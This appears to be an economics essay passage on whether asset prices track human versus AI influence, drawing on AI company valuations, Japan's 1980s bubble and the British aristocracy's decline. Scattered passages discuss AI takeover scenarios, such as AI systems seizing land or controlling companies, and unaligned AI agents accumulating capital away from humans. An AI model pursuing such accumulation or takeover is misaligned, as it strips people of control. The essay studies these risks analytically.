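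Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used legal filings to value each class of share in 135 private US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They estimated that the reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and that almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

How much this matters for OpenAI depends on the terms its new investors received. By mid-November it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in exchange for only about 1.2% of the company. Its reported valuation rose from $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), an increase of almost $400 billion, or more than 26 times the new money. A private valuation can also turn out to be low. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in the spring (Fortune, 2026), and public investors bought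 shares at a valuation about 50% higher in November.

### How a rising valuation produced a loss

Anthropic's rising value increased its reported loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. Its operating loss was only $567 million, and most of the rest came from the rising value of its convertible notes.

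A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through notes that convert into 100 million shares, each worth $100. If the share price rises to $250, the notes are worth $25 billion. A company that reports its notes at current value then records a $25 billion debt and a $15 billion loss, although no cash leaves the company. The noteholders have gained $15 billion because they can get shares at the old price, and the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

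The effect was even larger in the first half of the year, when Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that loss to the same revaluation and notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that period. Amazon, one of the noteholders, invested $8.0 billion from 2023 to 2025 in convertible notes that are now converting into nonvoting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

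Anthropic's reported losses came mainly from investors' growing confidence in it, so its net income was a misleading sign of serious trouble. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

### Growth, discount rates and share prices

Even a price that nobody disputes combines several things, and only some of them concern what a company will be able to do. The standard pricing formula separates them. Let D be next year's dividend, g the rate at which dividends grow, and r the discount rate. A share is worth the sum of its future dividends, each discounted for the years until it arrives:

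P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. If r is greater than g, the terms shrink and the sum is:

P = D/(r − g)

The table shows three cases with D = 1.

| Discount rate r | Growth g | Price P | Part of the price from dividends after year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33 | 57% |
| 8% | 6% | 50 | 69% |
| 12% | 8% | 25 | 48% |

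One extra percentage point of growth raises the price by half, from 33 to 50. But faster growth can come with a lower price if investors also require a higher return. In the last row, the company grows fastest and pays the highest dividend in every year after the first, but has the lowest price.

In each case, about half or more of the price comes from dividends more than 20 years away. If advanced AI arrives before then, the price depends on whether the company's shareholders can still collect its earnings.

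The formula does not apply to a company while it grows as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. Analysts usually forecast the fast years separately and apply the formula to the slower years that follow. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its spring valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times its annual rate in the third quarter. It would also need to keep 40% to 50% of that revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. If it kept less than 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would fall by 70% to 81%, to less than $300 billion. Price competition could cause such a fall even if Anthropic's models remained as capable and widely used.

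### Transformative AI and interest rates

The discount rate might itself depend on AI, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They define transformative AI as AI that causes either explosive economic growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die soon. Either belief should reduce saving and raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

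A common formula for the real interest rate, with a term for extinction risk, is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, and investors require no extra return for risk, the share price becomes:

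P = D/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)

The effect of growth on the price now depends on γ. Suppose D = 1, ρ = 2%, δ = 0 and γ = 2. With growth of 2% a year the price is 25, and with growth of 10% it falls to about 8. If γ = 1, the price is 50 at any growth rate, and if γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Extinction risk always lowers the price. With γ = 2 and 2% growth, a 1% annual chance of extinction cuts it from 25 to 20.

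For this reason, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish regard interest rates as a better sign than share prices of whether investors expect transformative AI. By the same argument, total market wealth could fall just as AI was becoming more powerful. An AI company could still do well if its profits grew much faster than the economy, and its share of total wealth would then rise partly because other assets had lost value.

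Peck and Phillips report that the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.30% at the start of October 2026, a level it has rarely reached since 2002. This high yield is weak evidence about what investors expect from AI, because it includes compensation for expected inflation, and Peck and Phillips describe inflationary pressure from the Iran war as a major influence on markets that quarter.

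### AI shares as a hedge

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gives a reason why AI shares might instead be expensive relative to the profits investors expect. In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), he considers a future in which AI advances suddenly and leaves the typical investor much worse off, for example by making their work worthless. AI shares might do well in that future. Investors would then value them as insurance and accept a lower average return.

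Suppose an AI share will pay $1 in an ordinary future, which has a 90% chance of happening, and $3 in a future where most people have lost their jobs to AI, which has a 10% chance. The average payment is $1.20. If investors would be so much poorer in the second future that each dollar would matter four times as much to them, the share sells for about $1.62, ignoring interest, which is 35% more than its average payment.

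Anyone who ignored the insurance value would overestimate either the probability of the second future or the profits AI companies would make in it. The price could also rise because people became more afraid of losing their jobs, even if nobody changed their forecast of AI profits.

The insurance is worth something only if AI companies still pay their shareholders after such an upheaval. It also protects very few of the people who might need it, since the poorer half of American households own hardly any shares.

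### Two ways of counting AI companies

These price movements affect the measured human share only if AI company stock counts as AI's wealth. A researcher might count it that way as a rough substitute for the assets that AI systems direct, which nobody measures. Suppose the world has 30 units of AI company stock and 550 units of other wealth. The price of AI stock then doubles, while the companies' output stays the same.

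| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' shares | 30 | 60 |
| All other wealth | 550 | 550 |
| AI's share, if AI companies' equity counts as AI's | 5% | 10% |
| AI's share, by legal owner | 0% | 0% |

Under the first method, the human share falls from about 95% to 90%. This is just below the level at which humans and AI have equal long-run influence in Christiano's example of unequal saving. A rise in stock prices would therefore appear to move most long-run influence from humans to AI, even though no AI had gained control of anything.

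Counting by legal owner avoids this false alarm, but it would miss a real takeover of these companies by AI systems. Another method is to hold share prices constant and count only new data centres and equipment, as economists do when they separate volume effects from price effects, but this would miss a company that trained a far more capable model on the chips it already had.

Under the first method, the choice of companies matters even more than price changes. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $3.4 trillion, or 0.6% of the $600 trillion McKinsey estimated for global wealth at the start of 2025. Adding Nvidia raises the share to 1.2%. It would reach 5% only if the list also included Apple, Microsoft and other large technology companies, where people still run most of the business.

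### The case for using prices

Nevertheless, investors lose money when they misjudge an AI company's prospects, which gives market prices an advantage over most other estimates. Investors who know something about a company can profit by trading on it, and their trades move the price. OpenAI could not persuade investors to value it at $1.4 trillion, and EconoTimes later reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion through November, no higher than two months earlier.

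Prices also fit the companies' known sales reasonably well. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and OpenAI had $10 billion. Anthropic's early December price valued it at about 32 times that revenue, annualised, and OpenAI's November valuation was about 31 times. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic's offer price two weeks earlier valued it at only 22 times revenue. Still, investors gave the higher value to the company with more sales and much smaller losses.

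A high valuation also helps a company gain the power that investors expect it to have. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November by selling about 8% of its shares. At half the price, it would have had to sell about 16% to raise as much. It can spend the money on chips and data centres, and it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. High share prices can therefore fund physical capacity fairly directly, even if the optimism behind them later proves mistaken.

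The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Several of these companies sell chips or computing to AI companies, so they gain when Anthropic has more to spend. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than purchases by investors that sell it nothing.

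Anthropic also uses equipment it does not own. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a financing company with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees, bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Those chips would appear on the financing company's balance sheet, though Anthropic decides what to run on them.

Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that an earlier version of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing contracts that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. Its September funds and the November share sales together come to about $266 billion, or 30% of its total commitments. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales, so how much computing Anthropic can eventually afford depends partly on its valuation staying high.

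## Japan's asset bubble, and when paper wealth can be spent

In the late 1980s Japan's share of the world's market wealth rose steeply and then fell back, mostly because of changes in prices. The economist Robert Barsky calculates that the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, tripled in real terms between January 1985 and December 1989. By the middle of 1992 it was less than 20% above its January 1985 level. Land prices fell more slowly. Japan's land was worth ¥1,327 trillion in 1986, ¥2,452 trillion in 1990 and ¥1,300 trillion in 2003 (Unayama and Yoshikawa, *Land Trades During the Bubble Period and the Results of Capital Gains/Losses*, 2021).

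### How large Japan looked

*Land and Stock Prices in Japan* (Stone and Ziemba, 2012) reports an estimate that all Japanese land was worth nearly $20 trillion in late 1991. That was more than 20% of the world's wealth and about five times the value of American land, although the United States is about 25 times larger. By the same estimates, the land under the Emperor's Palace in Tokyo was worth about as much as all the land in California.

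Japan's stock market also looked like the world's largest. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2019), in *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2019*, put it at 41% of the world index at the start of the 1990s, against 30% for the United States. But Japanese companies owned a lot of each other's shares, which inflates the total. French and Poterba (1991), in *Were Japanese stock prices too high?*, explain this with two firms that each have $100 of physical assets and $100 of shares. Firm A issues $50 of new shares and uses the money to buy half of firm B. A's shares are now worth $150 and B's are still worth $100, so the market seems to have grown from $200 to $250 although nobody has built anything. The correction is:

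value held outside companies = (1 − s) × total market value

Here s is the fraction of shares that companies hold. In the example, s is 50/250, or 20%, and the formula gives the original $200. For Japan at the end of 1989, s was about half, so the correction reduces the market from $4.1 trillion to $2.0 trillion. This makes Japan's share of world equities 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the United States. Even after this correction, Japan's share doubled from 13.7% in 1985 to 28.7% in 1988.

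Some of the rise had ordinary causes. The Bank of Japan halved its official lending rate from 5% to 2.5% between January 1986 and February 1987, and Tokyo was becoming a more important financial centre. But if land is worth the present value of its future rents, rents should have risen roughly in line with prices unless interest rates or expected growth changed a lot. *Land Prices and House Prices in Japan* (Noguchi 1994) provides indices for both rents and prices.

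| 1990 level as a multiple of 1985 | Tokyo | Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Price of commercial land | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Office rents | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Share prices were similarly hard to justify. French and Poterba found that accounting differences explained about half of the long-run gap between Japanese and American price-earnings ratios, but not the doubling of the Japanese ratio in 1986. Shiratsuka notes in *The asset price bubble in Japan in the 1980s* that 1990 share prices implied nominal output would grow about 8% a year, which was unlikely when inflation was so low.

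### Output, trade and international influence

Japan's output grew by 30% in current yen between 1985 and 1990, on Noguchi's figures, while the value of its land rose by 85% in only four years. Its share of world goods exports fell from about 9% to about 8%. Its share of world output, measured in dollars, rose from about 11% in 1985 to about 14% in 1990. That share kept rising after the bubble burst, to nearly 18% in the mid-1990s, because the yen was gaining value. Anyone using asset prices to track Japan's economic weight after 1990 would therefore have thought it was shrinking while its share of world output was still growing.

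Japan's say in international decisions changed less than its wealth. It had already helped negotiate the Plaza Accord on exchange rates in September 1985, before most of the boom. In 1990 IMF members agreed to raise Japan's quota, which largely determines its votes, from just under 5% of the total to about 6%, moving it from fifth place to joint second. The formulas behind quotas use output, trade and reserves, not land or share prices, and the change took effect only in late 1992, when the Nikkei had lost more than half its value. Japan never obtained a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It paid about $13 billion towards the 1991 Gulf War, and Kuwait then left it out of a newspaper advertisement thanking the countries that had helped.

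Japan's foreign assets outlasted the bubble. Japan built them up largely through trade surpluses, which is a volume effect, and it remained the world's largest net creditor until 2023.

Economists disagree about how much damage the fall in prices did. *It Takes More Than a Bubble to Become Japan* (Posen 2003) argues that other problems caused most of Japan's later troubles. Shiratsuka gives the crash a larger role, because banks had accepted land as collateral and their losses made it harder for them to lend to growing firms. If Shiratsuka is right, paper wealth can have real effects even if nobody sells it. Suppose a company borrows ¥70 million against land worth ¥100 million and spends the money. If the land then falls by 47%, as Japanese land did between 1990 and 2003, it is worth ¥53 million, which no longer covers the debt. The company has spent some of its paper wealth by borrowing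 against it, but the company or its bank has to bear the loss.

### Rockefeller Center and other purchases

Japanese companies invested $77.3 billion in the United States between 1985 and 1993, according to PERE's *A retreat from Rockefeller Center*. That was only about 0.4% of what Japanese land was supposedly worth in 1991.

The best-known purchase was Rockefeller Center, a group of office towers in Manhattan. *Behind the Fall of Rockefeller Center* (Hylton, 1995) reports that Mitsubishi Estate paid $1.4 billion for 80% of it, double what its rival Mitsui Fudosan was preparing to offer. Forecasts that office rents would reach $75 a square foot by 1994 had helped to attract Mitsubishi, but rents in comparable parts of Manhattan fell below $30. The Center's annual shortfall grew from $50 million in 1992 to $139 million in 1994, and in May 1995 Mitsubishi pushed it into bankruptcy. The Roanoke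 Times reported that the owners planned that September to surrender it to the trust that held the mortgage.

Mitsubishi had also made little use of its control. When it bought its first 51%, a Rockefeller Group spokeswoman expected no significant changes in management objectives or personnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockefellers Sell Japanese Most of Realty Unit*. Hylton blames much of what followed on Mitsubishi's decision to act like a minor investor and leave the Rockefellers' people in charge.

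The Los Angeles Times' *Rockefeller Center Owners File Chapter 11; Market Cited* (1995) lists other bad investments. Aoki bought the Westin hotel company for $1.5 billion in 1988 and agreed to sell it for $561 million in 1994. Matsushita agreed to sell 80% of the entertainment company MCA after relations between the two broke down. Sony overpaid for Columbia Pictures and wrote off $2.7 billion, but it got lasting control of a major film company.

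### Why a group cannot spend all its paper wealth

A market price holds only for small sales. Someone with much more to sell has to attract buyers who value the asset less, so the price falls as the sale proceeds. The fall also reduces the value of whatever the seller has left.

To spend its paper wealth, a whole country must also find buyers abroad. Unayama and Yoshikawa calculate that Japanese households sold ¥136 trillion more land than they bought, or about 6% of the 1990 total. Companies were among the main buyers, and they took huge losses when prices fell. These sales made some households rich at the companies' expense, but sales between Japanese owners gave Japan no additional resources.

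Japan could have sold its expensive shares to foreign investors in return for something else, but those investors were selling. French and Poterba show that foreigners held 8.8% of Japanese shares in 1984 and 4.3% in 1989, and were net sellers in each of the last five years of the decade. Japan as a group was therefore buying shares at bubble prices when it needed to sell them. Humanity as a whole would have even fewer outside buyers to choose from, since only AI systems could fill that role.

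The Japanese government's sale of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the former state telephone monopoly, shows what can happen to a large seller. When NTT listed in February 1987, at 285 times its earnings, the government had sold 1.95 million of the company's 15.6 million shares and held the other 13.65 million. The share price peaked that year at ¥3.18 million, valuing the government's holding at ¥43.4 trillion on paper. The table uses sale prices published by NTT and the December 1990 price in the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing: Japan to Resume NTT Sales*.

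| Government's NTT shares | Number (millions) | Price per share | Value (trillions of yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in November 1987 | 1.95 | ¥2,550,000 | 4.97 |
| Sold in October 1988 | 1.50 | ¥1,900,000 | 2.85 |
| Still held in December 1990 | 10.20 | ¥1,040,000 | 10.61 |
| Total | 13.65 | | 18.43 |

By the end of 1990, the government's sale proceeds and remaining shares were together worth about 42% of the paper value at the peak. The whole market fell in 1990, so selling was not the only cause of the shortfall. But officials clearly worried about the effect of their own sales. During the November 1987 sale, the finance ministry pressed institutional investors to help keep the price in "a desired range", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of telephone stock gets Japan's privatization off to a good start*. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Delays Stock Sale* (1989) reported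 that the government postponed another sale that year because it feared hurting the stock market. In 1990 the government announced plans to sell about 500,000 shares a year, but it sold none until December 1998, when it got ¥855,000 per share.

Even the prospect of a sale can lower an asset's price. The Japan Times' *NTT share price falls to new low* (2002) reports that NTT shares fell to a record low of ¥377,000 amid fears that a planned government sale would put too many shares on the market. Investors were also worried about NTT's profits, so the planned sale explains only part of the fall.

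### AOL and Time Warner

Paper wealth can still bring control if its owner exchanges it before its value falls. In January 2000 the internet provider AOL agreed to merge with Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines and cable networks, including CNN. AOL had less than a fifth of the two companies' combined revenue, but investors valued it at about $163 billion, nearly twice as much as Time Warner.

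AOL paid with shares, so it did not need to find buyers for $100 billion of its stock for cash. Each AOL share became one share in the new company, and each Time Warner share became one and a half. AOL's shareholders received about 55% of the merged company. AOL had made up about 66% of the combined market value, so its shareholders gave up some paper wealth to persuade Time Warner to accept.

The dot-com bubble burst soon afterwards. AOL's shares fell by roughly a third before the merger closed in January 2001, but the terms were fixed, so its shareholders still got 55% of the merged company. In 2002 that company lost almost $99 billion, mostly because it wrote down the value of its businesses. Former Time Warner shareholders shared in those losses, since they now owned 45% of an internet business worth far less than they had expected.

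AOL's shareholders gained a majority of the shares but not full control. The two sides had equal board seats, and Time Warner's Gerald Levin became chief executive while AOL's Steve Case became chairman. In 2003, Case gave up the chairmanship and the company dropped AOL from its name. The exchange gave AOL's shareholders a lasting claim on Time Warner's businesses, but AOL's managers had a major say in running them for only a few years.

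### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Elon Musk gained much fuller control of Twitter in 2022. In April he agreed to buy it for about $44 billion, with help from other investors and $13 billion of bank loans. Much of his own money came from selling shares in Tesla, the carmaker he runs. He sold about $8.5 billion of them that month and another $6.9 billion in August.

Tesla's shares fell by 12% on the day after the purchase was agreed, cutting the company's market value by more than $120 billion. Investors may have feared that Musk would sell more shares or spend less time on Tesla. But he needed to sell less than a tenth of his Tesla shares, which were worth roughly $170 billion. The shares he sold in April for $8.5 billion would have brought only about $3 billion at Tesla's low in January 2023.

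Musk tried to withdraw in July, and Twitter sued to hold him to the agreement. After the purchase closed in October, he dissolved the board, dismissed the top executives and soon cut about half the staff. He also changed the rules on what people could post. By late 2023 Fidelity, another investor, had written down its stake by more than 70%, but Musk had as much control of the company as before.

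Japan could not have acted as Musk did, because no one person or organisation could decide to exchange the country's wealth. Millions of households and companies owned the land and shares, each with its own reasons to hold or sell. Musk and AOL's board could each choose a single target and offer enough to win over its shareholders. They also fixed the terms before most of the fall in their companies' share prices. Mitsubishi could make such decisions too, and the Rockefellers were willing to sell, but it bought an asset whose price was about to collapse and left others to run it.

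### Would averaging or book value help?

Like a jump in AI share prices, a bubble raises the measured share of wealth held by whoever owns the expensive assets and lowers everyone else's. The distortion reverses when prices fall. If one country's land makes up 20% of world wealth and its price halves, the share of all other assets rises from 80% to 89%, although their owners have gained nothing they could use.

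Averaging over several years would reduce the distortion. The table shows such averages for Japan's share of world equities, based on French and Poterba's corrected figures, which are year-end values except for June 1990.

| Measure of Japan's share | 1985 | 1989 | June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 13.7% | 25.4% | 20.8% |
| Average of the last five readings | 12.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% |
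| Average of the last ten readings | 10.9% | 16.8% | 18.0% |

The ten-reading average removes much of the peak, but both averages were still rising in 1990 after the actual share had started to fall. An average is also slow to show a lasting change. If the human share of wealth fell from 99% to 80% in one year and stayed there, a ten-year average would still be 97% at the end of that year. This delay is a serious weakness if AI might permanently change who holds influence within a few years.

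Averaging also cannot show whether a high share is a bubble. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the United States at about 62% of world equity value, even though its share of world output has fallen since the late 1940s. If that valuation lasts another decade, the average will rise to match it, whether or not the valuation is justified.

Valuing companies at book value would remove the bubble in Japan's share prices but leave most of the bubble in its wealth. National accountants generally record land, including land that companies own, at current market prices, and Japanese land was worth several times as much as Japanese shares. They could record land at its original purchase price instead, but a company that bought a plot in 1950 would then look far poorer than one that bought the plot next door in 1989.

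Noguchi's method of estimating land values from office rents is more promising because it checks prices against what people pay to use the asset. At most of the Tokyo locations he examined, the market price was about twice his estimate. But he chose assumptions that made the estimate match the market price in Tokyo's central business district, so the method could not detect a bubble there. It would also be hard to apply to AI companies, whose value depends mostly on future earnings.

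These corrections would also miss some real power. In January 2000, AOL would have looked far too small to take over Time Warner if measured by its book value or its average value over the previous decade, but its inflated share price made the merger possible.

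## Landed wealth in industrial Britain: when the relative prices of assets change

Japanese land prices rose and fell back within about fifteen years, whereas land in Britain permanently lost its place as the main form of wealth. The people who owned most of the land also governed the country, so their history is a long record of both wealth and political power.

### Land as a share of British wealth

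*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) estimates that British farmland was worth between four and five years of national income around 1700. Total British wealth was worth roughly six and a half to seven years of income, so farmland made up about two thirds of it. By 1910 total wealth had risen slightly, to 7.2 years of income, but farmland was worth less than one year. Housing, factories, railways and foreign investments had replaced it.

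A few thousand people owned most of England's arable land in 1874. According to figures cited in *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017), 363 landowners, most of them titled, held 24% of it in estates of at least 10,000 acres. Another 3,000, mostly untitled gentry, held 29%.

Cheap American wheat and refrigerated foreign meat reduced British farmers' incomes and the rents they could pay. Bond and Morton (2024) report in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* that farmland lost almost two thirds of its inflation-adjusted value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth. A landowner's share of wealth could therefore fall during those years even if he sold no land.

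### Rich families and the loss of power

Holders of inherited titles had seats in the House of Lords, which could veto laws. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Parliament Act 1911 then ended their veto over taxes and spending, and reduced their veto over most other laws to a delay of about two years.

Later reforms removed the hereditary peers themselves. In 1999 Parliament excluded most of the 750 but let 92 stay, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* abolished the remaining 92 places from 29 April 2026. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) notes that 29 hereditary peers have received life peerages, which they cannot pass on.

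Their fortunes lasted much better. Bond and Morton used probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, for 3,074 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. The average estate was £11.9 million in 2018 prices, and the median peer was a millionaire throughout. In most years the peers' average wealth was several times the average for the richest 1% of Britons.

Peers became poorer in the twentieth century. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts their average wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the first decades of the century and about £5 million later. Bond and Morton find that the decline began after the First World War. An earlier paper from the same research, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates serious decline to the Second World War, and finds that the wealth of businessmen with new titles had masked earlier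 losses.

Inheritance tax probably explains part of the fall. Its top rate was 8% in 1894, rose from 20% to 40% in 1920, and later reached 80%. If an estate did not grow and was taxed at each of three deaths, the family would keep 22% of it at a 40% rate and 78% at an 8% rate. But other rich families' share of wealth fell too. The richest 1% owned about 70% of British wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s, and the peers' fortunes declined in a similar way.

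Bond and Morton found no link between peers' estates and farmland prices, and inferred that many peers had moved money out of land before its price fell. They left out land held in family settlements, the usual arrangement for great estates, which makes this inference less secure. Probate records also omit trusts and gifts made during life, so they probably understate how much wealth some families kept.

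The peers therefore lost their veto while their fortunes were still near their peak. Anyone who judged the peers' influence by their personal wealth would have had no warning. Farmland prices were a better warning, since they had been falling for decades. Losing the veto may have contributed to the later decline in their wealth, because after 1911 the Lords could no longer block higher inheritance taxes.

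Swedish inventories of what people owned at death show more clearly how a class can decline while some of its families prosper.

| Swedish nobles | 1750 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all private wealth | 29% | 5% |
| Average wealth, compared with the average Swede | 60 times | 19 times |
| Nobles poorer than the average Swede | About 10% | 40% |
| Share of noble wealth held by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 82% |

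A closed group can also lose wealth share simply because the rest of the population grows faster. The first two rows imply that nobles fell from about 0.48% to 0.26% of the population. If their numbers had kept pace with the population, they would have had about 9% of Swedish wealth in 1900, not 5%.

Land prices had the opposite effect in Sweden than in Britain. Swedish land prices rose much faster than consumer prices in the nineteenth century, and by 1900 titled nobles held 69% of their wealth in rural property. A member of the Ramel family was among the three richest nobles in each of the samples for 1750, 1800 and 1900. But the nobles' share of private wealth still fell because other groups gained more, and by 1900 the urban middle class held 57%.

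### Which prices to use

These histories mix volume effects with price effects, which a small example can separate. One group owns 10 units of land and another owns 1,000 machines. The price of a machine then falls from 1 to 0.2, and nobody buys, sells or builds anything.

| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 10 units of land, at 10 each | 100 | 100 |
| Value of 1,000 machines | 1,000 | 200 |
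| Landowners' share | 9% | 33% |

The landowners' share has more than tripled, although the holdings are the same. In practice, machines usually become cheap because people are making more of them. Suppose the number of machines rises to 5,000 as the price falls. The change in the landowners' share then depends on which prices a statistician uses.

| Prices applied | Landowners' share before | Landowners' share after |
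|---|---|---|
| The prices of each date | 9% | 9% |
| Old prices at both dates | 9% | 2% |
| New prices at both dates | 33% | 9% |

Depending on the prices used, the landowners have kept their share, lost most of it, or lost about three quarters of it from a much higher starting point, and none of these answers is wrong. Prices at each date measure what the owners could get by trading. The landowners have gained by that measure, since their land would once have bought 100 machines and would now buy 500. Fixed prices measure how the quantities changed, and the other group now has five times as many machines. If those machines do research or guard buildings, their number may matter more than their price.

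### The Baumol effect

Prices often move this way. When one thing becomes plentiful, another that stays scarce generally becomes more expensive by comparison, provided people still want it and cannot easily replace it. The economist William Baumol explained the effect with musicians. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

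The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Let M be the number of machines and L the amount of land. In a standard model where σ is constant and each input earns what an extra unit of it would add to output:

income from machines / income from land = k × (M/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here k is a constant. Adding machines increases the number earning income but reduces what each one earns. If σ is below 1, the drop in earnings per machine, relative to land, outweighs the increase in number, so the machine owners' share of income falls. The table starts with income divided equally and then multiplies the number of machines by ten.

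| σ | Machines' share of income before | Machines' share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |

Early America is an example of the first row, with land as the plentiful input. Americans had far more land per person than Europeans, but Piketty and Zucman estimate that their farmland was worth only one to two years of national income, against three to four in Europe. There was more land than the available workers could use productively.

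The effect also helps explain why industrial growth did not protect British landowners. British farmland was scarce only while food was expensive to ship. Once ships could carry grain cheaply, the American prairies became a close substitute for British farmland.

The Baumol effect could cause a misleading rise in the human wealth share. Suppose people own all the land, AI systems direct all the machines, and σ is 0.5. A tenfold increase in machines would raise the human share of income from 50% to 91%. Wealth shares would change in the same way if both assets sold for the same multiple of their income. Some of that gain would be real influence, because whoever ran the machines would have to pay for land. But AI systems with ten times as many machines might also find it much easier to seize the land, even though their share of wealth would have fallen.

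### Millidge's argument from the aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the aristocracy to argue against the common hope that people will live well and stay in charge under advanced AI because they own the capital, even if machines do all the work. Aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but still lost their dominance. Millidge expects the same to happen to humans, even if the transition is peaceful.

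A technological revolution creates new forms of capital. Factories and railways earned more than farms and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook wealthy landowners. Advanced AI may also create valuable assets that nobody can buy today, and owning today's assets may be little help in getting them.

Millidge argues that investors cannot avoid this problem by diversifying, because nobody can buy a part of everything. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new firms that outsiders struggle to find or invest in. Some of those firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the ownership.

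The third reason is that newcomers keep some of the gains. A landlord knew roughly what a farm could produce, so he could take most of the surplus as rent. But he did not know what a factory site was worth to an industrialist, who could therefore keep a large part of the profit. Humans who rented capital to independent AI agents would face a similar problem. The agents could keep some of their earnings, invest them, and own more capital over time.

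Small losses of share compound over time. If the original owners keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, they have about 37% of the total after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half of new value in practice. If they kept half of their share in each round, they would have about 3% after five rounds.

This calculation assumes that wealth flows only from the original owners to newcomers. Suppose instead that the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round, and newcomers lose 0.5% of theirs to the original owners, perhaps by paying them for land. The original owners' share then settles at 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or one third. Whether humans end up with nothing therefore depends on whether AI agents continue to need anything humans own.

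One reply to Millidge is that many heirs of the aristocracy are still rich, and British probate records support this. However, British peers were an unusually small and wealthy group, and two in five Swedish nobles were poorer than the average Swede by 1900. Millidge also accepts that the heirs often live well. He expects that most people will also live better after advanced AI arrives, but will have less and less say over the economy.

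A more serious reply is that an aligned AI system, with no goals beyond its owner's, would have no reason to keep a surplus for itself. Landlords had to bargain with industrialists and workers because those groups had aims of their own. If aristocrats had owned 90% of the capital in 1800, and 90% of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, the aristocrats would probably have kept about 90% of the new wealth. Christiano's 2014 model relies on the same mechanism. The reply holds only if people can build aligned systems that are about as capable as systems with other goals.

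### Trammell's argument that early owners keep their share

The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge. He expects full automation to let the richest people at the time extend their lead.

Trammell argues that two forces have limited inherited wealth until now. Capital has needed workers, so building more of it has reduced the return on each unit and raised wages. He compares capital to hammers, which lose value when there are not enough hands to use them. New entrepreneurs have also taken market share from the owners of old fortunes. Full automation would remove both limits. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because other robots could operate them, and the best entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owned.

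Differences in saving and returns would then compound. If owner A reinvests a fraction s_A of an annual return r_A, and owner B reinvests s_B of r_B, their relative wealth after t years is:

A's wealth / B's wealth = starting ratio × ((1 + s_A r_A)/(1 + s_B r_B))^t

Suppose A starts with 1% of all wealth, earns 10% a year and reinvests nine tenths of it. Everyone else earns 8% and reinvests half. A's wealth grows by 9% a year and everyone else's by 4%, so A owns about 53% of all wealth after a century. Trammell thinks the rich will probably have both advantages, because they tend to save more and can afford investments with high fixed costs.

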